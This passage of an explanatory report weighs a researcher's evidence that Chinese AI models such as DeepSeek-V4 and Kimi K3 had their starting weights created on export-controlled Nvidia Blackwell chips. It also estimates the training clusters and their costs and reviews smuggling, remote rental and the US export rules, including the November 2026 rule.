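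The same claim would be less fair for DeepSeek V4 as a whole. Press coverage often treats V4 as a single model. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists "DeepSeek V4" and "Kimi K3.1" among the models with strong evidence, but the physical tests were on V4-Flash and K3.

Flash's result can't simply be applied to V4-Pro, because the two models have different layouts. A B300 reproduced Flash's rows, but it would not reproduce Pro's. Flash's result does bear on whether an AMD chip could explain Pro's traces. DeepSeek released the two models together and built them with the same training software, so if it started Flash on Nvidia chips, it probably started Pro on them too. DePue's reading of V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, also matches what DeepSeek disclosed. The evidence for Pro is therefore weaker than for Flash or K3,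 but somewhat stronger than for MiniMax-M3 or Ling-3.1-flash.

M3 and Ling-3.1-flash are hard to rank against each other. M3's 148-unit layout would be harder to produce on an AMD chip, but there is slightly more doubt about whether MiniMax started all of M3 from new weights.

Kimi K3.1-Pro is last in the table only because it shares K3's starting weights and so can't count as another case.

The ranking changes slightly if we ask whether each company had access to Blackwell chips at all. For DeepSeek, only one of two readings has to be correct, and the one from Flash is very strong. Moonshot's evidence comes from K3 and from the small newer part of Kimi K2.7-Code, which has a different layout. For MiniMax and Ant Group, the evidence comes from a single model each, with no physical test and no company statement about earlier hardware.

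### What outsiders can check

Readers can replay DePue's comparisons using the scripts and sample weights in his public repository, but Jones notes that publishing code is not independent replication. Jones's outlet had not reproduced the physical tests, and two days later Antipov knew of no full independent confirmation.

Finding a seed took trillions of attempts, but checking one takes a single attempt, so a sceptic can easily test DePue's matches by replaying the comparisons. The sceptic can first compare DePue's sample rows with the files on the developer's download page to confirm that they are genuine, then keep the seed and change the SM count from 148 to 147 or 132. If DePue is right, the match should disappear in any row beyond the first pass.

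Any computer can calculate Philox's numbers and apply the placement rule. Only the physical tests need a Blackwell chip, and testers can rent one, as DePue did when he reproduced K3's rows on a GB200.

The scripts are less useful for finding mistakes in DePue's reasoning, since anyone who runs them repeats his assumptions. Another researcher could check his reasoning better by writing a new program from PyTorch's public code. A blind test would be better still. Someone could create starting weights on several kinds of chip, including a partitioned MI300X, train the models for a while, and ask DePue to identify the chips. His 24 known models come close to this, but their hardware was public before he read them.

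A researcher could use Tong and colleagues' method, which identifies a model's seed from its predictions, to test whether MiniMax-M3 shares a starting point with M2. They designed the method to trace a model's origins through pre-training, where they found earlier fingerprinting methods unreliable. If M3 and M2 share a starting point, much of M3 probably began on Hopper chips, and DePue's reading would apply to only part of the model.

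## What do the traces leave unproved about training, location and the law?

A chip creates a model's starting weights in the first minutes of a project that lasts for months, so a match with a Blackwell chip is direct evidence only about those minutes. The match alone does not show that the companies trained on Blackwell, had thousands of the chips or obtained them illegally. DePue acknowledged in his executive summary for Unemployment Labs that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located", how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke export law.

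### From starting weights to training

In an ordinary training run, engineers submit a single program to a cluster. It builds the model, fills in the starting weights and goes straight on to the first batch of text, so the chips that create the starting weights also begin the training. Creating the weights on another system would take extra work and save almost no time.

Moving a model between systems is easy, though. Chips in a large cluster fail often, so training programs regularly save the weights to a file, called a checkpoint, and can resume from it on other machines. Kimi K3's starting weights take up about 5.56 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 75 minutes. Moonshot could have created the starting weights on a rented GB200 rack and trained the model in another country.

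It is safer to conclude that Blackwell chips did at least some of the training than that they did all of it. A company might move a model to other chips partway through training because its lease on a cluster ran out or a bigger cluster became available. Blackwell chips would have done none of the training only if the company moved the model almost as soon as it had created the weights. Engineers might also run a short trial on a few Blackwell chips before the main run on a Hopper cluster, but the Blackwell trace would survive only if they carried the trial's weights over. If they started again from scratch, the Hopper chips would create new starting weights with a Hopper layout.

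The 24 models with known hardware support this step too. Developers who disclose their hardware usually name the chips they trained on, while DePue identified the chips that created the starting weights. The two agreed for all 24 models. If one developer in eight had used different types of chip for the two jobs, the chance of 24 agreements would be about 4%. But the comparison can't reveal a move between chips with the same layout, such as from an H100 to an H200. Developers who disclose their hardware may also have simpler arrangements than companies that have to find restricted chips wherever they can.

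The chips used in later phases of training are harder to infer. Nvidia named the GB200 for only one phase of Nemotron-3 Ultra's training. Hugging Face found that Chinese developers increasingly mix in domestic chips, especially Huawei's Ascend series. If one of the four companies used domestic chips, it probably did so after pre-training, since Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers rarely pre-train large models on them.

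DePue correctly writes in his report that the match supports Blackwell training but doesn't prove it. His phrase "conclusive forensic evidence", from the X post that PC Format embedded, is justified only for the narrower claim that an Nvidia chip with a Blackwell layout created DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights. It is too strong for the claim that any of the six models was trained on Blackwell chips.

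Owen, who retrieved the report two days after publication, quotes its description of the patterns as "strongly suggestive" of initialization on Blackwell. That wording is more cautious than the post's, even though it concerns a smaller claim. He also points out that TechCrunch described the models as trained on the restricted chips, which goes further than the report. PC Format repeated DePue's claim but headed one section of its article "Proof? Unfortunately, only circumstantial evidence" (in translation).

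### How many chips would training have taken?

DePue estimated the size of each cluster by assuming that the company trained the model on the same type of chip that created its starting weights. He began with the amount of computation, which is about 6 × active weights × training tokens. For each token, a model performs about two operations per active weight to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more in the backward pass.

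He divided this total by the speed of one chip, which he put at 35% of its peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The result is the number of seconds one chip would need. Dividing that by the run's length in seconds gives the number of chips.

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of the method because DeepSeek disclosed how many chips it used. The table shows the calculation for V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the chips' peak speeds at 16-bit precision.

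| | DeepSeek-V3 on H800s | DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Blackwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active weights | 37 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Total operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Peak operations per second, one chip | 990 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| Operations per second at 35% | 347 trillion | 788 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 2.6 million | 3.4 million |
| Length of run | 54 days | 60 to 90 days |
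| Chips needed | About 2,000 | About 1,600 to 2,400 |

The V3 result is very close to what DeepSeek reported. The company said it used 2,048 H800s for about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training, which works out to 54 days. DePue's own figure for V3 is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which fits a run of six to eight weeks.

This confirms that the formula works, but not that 35% is the right figure for Blackwell. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where an H800's peak speed is twice its 16-bit peak. It achieved about 35% of the 16-bit peak, which is only about half that share of the 8-bit peak. The share could easily differ on a newer chip with newer software. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro mostly at 8-bit precision and reached 35% of Blackwell's 8-bit peak, it would have needed only half as many chips as the table shows.

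The formula also shows that DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro without Blackwell chips. The same run would have taken about 3,600 to 5,400 H800s, a large but plausible cluster. The model's size is therefore no evidence that DeepSeek trained it on Blackwell.

These are the estimates for all five runs in the 12 November text, with the cost of buying the chips at DePue's price of about $70,000 each. DePue gave no separate estimate for Kimi K3.1-Pro. It starts from the same seed as K3, and Moonshot describes it as a post-trained version of K3.

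| Model | Best estimate (chips) | Range (chips) | Cost at the best estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | $70–105 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | $140–175 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | $140–210 million |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | $35–42 million |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | $77–116 million |
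| All five | 6,600–9,250 | 2,600–27,000 | $460–650 million |

The ranges are wide because most of the inputs are guesses. Emergent notes that DeepSeek disclosed how much text it used for V4, but DePue had to estimate the amount for the other companies. At the speed used for V4-Pro above, his best estimate for K3 corresponds to about 20 trillion tokens, and doubling the amount of text would double the number of chips needed.

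DePue's best estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1,000 to 1,500 chips, is hard to reproduce. With 13 billion active weights, 32 trillion tokens and a run of six to eight weeks, the formula gives about 650 to 870. He presumably allowed for something the basic formula leaves out, or assumed a lower speed. The formula's result is still well within his wider range.

DePue's best estimates for DeepSeek's Flash and Pro add up to between 3,000 and 4,000 Blackwell chips. This fits a December 2025 story in The Information, which said the company was using "several thousand" of them to develop its next model. But his ranges are so wide that they would fit almost any number in the low thousands.

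The price of $70,000 a chip comes from a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, for use by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, would cost more than $2.5 billion. It covers buying and installing the chips, and renting them for one training run would be far cheaper. At $4 an hour, for example, V4-Pro's 3.4 million chip-hours would cost about $14 million, less than a tenth of the purchase price. DePue's figure of more than half a billion dollars for the five clusters is therefore a rough value for the equipment, not an estimate of what the companies spent.

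He added that the companies' total spending on export-controlled chips is "likely in the billions". The five estimates cover only the final training runs and leave out experiments, failed runs and the chips used to answer users' questions. Total spending must therefore be higher than the cost of those runs, but the estimates don't show how much higher, or how much of it went on Blackwell.

### Did DePue revise the estimates?

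On 16 November, Antipov gave higher figures than the 12 November text. He estimated about 4,500 chips for K3, about 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000.

DePue probably revised his report between 13 and 16 November. Antipov is unlikely to have got 12,000 by misreading the earlier version, because the best estimates there add up to 9,250 at most. Emergent still gave the original 500 to 3,000 chips per run on 13 November. Owen retrieved the report on 14 November under a slightly different title, *Chinese frontier AI models carry the fingerprint of export-controlled GPUs*, and described DePue as saying plainly that he was not confident in the numbers, a low confidence Antipov also mentions. A revision would explain all of this, but none of it is a dated correction from DePue himself.

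A different guess about the amount of training text could explain much of the change for K3. If Moonshot used as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the formula gives about 3,400 to 5,000 chips, close to the new figure. A different guess can't explain the increase for V4-Pro, because DeepSeek disclosed both the active weights and the amount of text. For that model, DePue must have assumed a shorter run or a lower speed, or changed the method in some other way.

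The later figures probably better reflect DePue's current view. At $70,000 per chip, 12,000 chips would cost $840 million, and the new range would run from about $490 million to $1.5 billion. The figure of 4,500 chips for K3 is well inside the original range of 1,000 to 8,000, so the change matters less than it seems. Both versions suggest clusters of thousands of chips for the largest models, if the companies trained them on Blackwell.

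### Where could the chips have been?

A GB200 places the same numbers in the same positions wherever it is, so the traces don't show where it was used. The chips need not have gone to China, despite the subtitle "How Did They Get There?" on Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The companies could have used smuggled chips in China, bought chips through subsidiaries abroad or rented them from foreign data centres.

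Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said the chips DeepSeek used first went into data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them. After companies that develop server equipment inspected them there, the sources said, smugglers took the systems apart and shipped the chips to China. The US official who later placed DeepSeek's chips in Inner Mongolia would not say how the company had obtained them, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.

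In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that smuggling was unlikely because a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). But a handful of lorries could carry enough systems to match DePue's original estimate for K3, which comes to between 28 and 42 racks of 72 GPUs, or up to about 84 tonnes. Smugglers could also take the racks apart, as they reportedly did with DeepSeek's systems.

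Engineers in China can rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by China Money Network, gave the example of a customer in Shenzhen using GPUs in Johor, Malaysia. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. That would fit renting, although according to the US government's account in Ferreira, Moonshot also bought Blackwell systems.

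Chinese companies may also have bought chips through their overseas subsidiaries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported that US officials worried about a gap in the rules for these subsidiaries. A subsidiary could then keep the chips in its own data centre abroad and let its parent company use them remotely.

There were enough chips on the market for any of these routes. Сизов (2026), in *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Even DePue's higher figure of 12,000 chips for all five runs is less than 5% of that total, though the total includes older chips as well as Blackwell.

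Reported smuggling is also large compared with 12,000 chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, a piece for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. An eight-GPU B300 server draws about 14.5 kilowatts, so 12,000 chips in such servers would draw about 22 megawatts, or roughly 1.5% of 1.5 gigawatts. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese government records, corporate data and Southeast Asian trade data, and concluded that China had repeatedly obtained restricted chips by exploiting gaps in enforcement and in coordination between countries.

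The chip type is a weak clue about location. A liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs is harder to move and reassemble than an ordinary eight-GPU server, so the GB200 or GB300 readings for V4-Pro, the Kimi models and Ling-3.1-flash fit rented racks slightly better than smuggled ones. But a company with enough money and skilled engineers could rebuild a rack in China, so the readings don't prove where the racks were.

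### What did US law allow when the companies made the models?

The five sets of starting weights probably date from between late 2025 and July 2026. Throughout that time, US law prohibited sending Blackwell chips to China without a licence, and nobody had reported one. But the main controls covered where a chip went, not who used it, so a data centre in Malaysia could generally import Blackwell chips lawfully and rent them to a Chinese company. Сизов therefore cautioned that the traces did not necessarily mean anyone had broken export law.

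The law was less clear about overseas subsidiaries. According to the TechCrunch story that Owen draws on, the ban covered exports to Chinese-owned firms as well as to China. But Stanciuc reported on 5 June 2026 that officials feared Chinese companies had got around this, and that new guidance was meant to close the gap. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had probably created the starting weights for their Blackwell models by then. Ant Group may have created those for Ling-3.1-flash shortly before or after the guidance, and it could have bought the chips much earlier.

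| How the company got access | Location of the chips | Position under US rules when it created the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smuggled chips | China | Illegal without an export licence |
| Purchase by an overseas subsidiary | Outside China | Disputed until at least the guidance of June 2026 |
| Rental from a foreign data centre | Outside China | Generally allowed, if the data centre had obtained the chips lawfully |

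Even if the chips were exported illegally, that would not show that the developer had broken the law. The offender might be a dealer who lied about where the chips were going, or a data centre that resold them. An investigator would need shipping records, serial numbers or evidence about the buyers. The published weights contain none of this evidence, though they can give an investigator a reason to look for it.

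The older Hopper models are not clearly legal either. Allen told Congress in 2025 that Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China for about a year, until the US government tightened the rules in October 2023, and that it sold an enormous number there. The H100 had never been legally available in China, so DeepSeek would have confessed to illegal activity by admitting it used H100s in its data centre. The H800 and H100 share a layout, so the change from Hopper to Blackwell is not necessarily a change from legal chips to illegal ones.

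A Hopper trace in a new Chinese model may have a legal source, because the US has relaxed its rules on exporting the H200, a Hopper chip. Antipov dates the change to January 2026. According to Сизов, Nvidia has to send the chips by a roundabout route so that the US can collect its 25% as a tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. China Money Network reported, however, that US conditions had complicated shipments and that Beijing was hesitant to buy.

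### What changed in November 2026?

On 16 November, four days after DePue's report, the Commerce Department announced a rule against what officials call the remote access loophole. Wright (2026), in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, describes the rule as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls through data centres in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia. DePue's report is unlikely to have prompted the rule, because the department could hardly have drafted it in four days.

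The rule still controls shipments, but whether a shipment needs a licence will depend partly on who uses the chips. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), exporters will need a licence to send advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries. The rule takes effect after 90 days, which would be mid-February 2027. A Malaysian data centre that wants new Blackwell chips may then have to choose between serving Chinese customers and getting the chips more easily.

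*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. The Commerce Department's rule is interim, and a related bill is pending in the Senate, so the terms may change again.

The new rule doesn't make earlier rentals illegal, and all six models came out before the Commerce Department announced it. If the companies rented Blackwell chips abroad under the old rules, the new rule would affect only their later models. Even after February, a Blackwell trace won't prove a violation. The word "significant" suggests that small rentals may still be allowed without a licence, and a small rental could leave the same trace as a cluster of 3,000 chips.

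### Have Nvidia or the two governments replied?

Nvidia, the US government and Chinese officials do not appear to have replied publicly to DePue's report by early December 2026. Their general statements about chip smuggling and export controls neither confirm nor dispute his readings.

Nvidia's position on smuggling has changed. In May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When The Information published its story about DeepSeek that December, Nvidia said such smuggling "seems far-fetched". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang, who had resigned as chief executive and since returned, told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He blamed leaks along a vast and complicated supply chain. His testimony makes smuggling a more credible explanation, but it doesn't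 show that any of the four companies used smuggled chips for these models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 22 November that Washington wanted to know who at Nvidia had overseen export compliance and who had known of possible failures, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). Nvidia's board had already begun overseeing export compliance directly. Republican Senator John Kennedy wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about his department's enforcement of the rules.

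Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also quoted Chinese experts who accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and using the scandal around Huang as a pretext for tighter controls. The experts, who were not speaking as officials, were responding to the pressure on Nvidia rather than to DePue's evidence.
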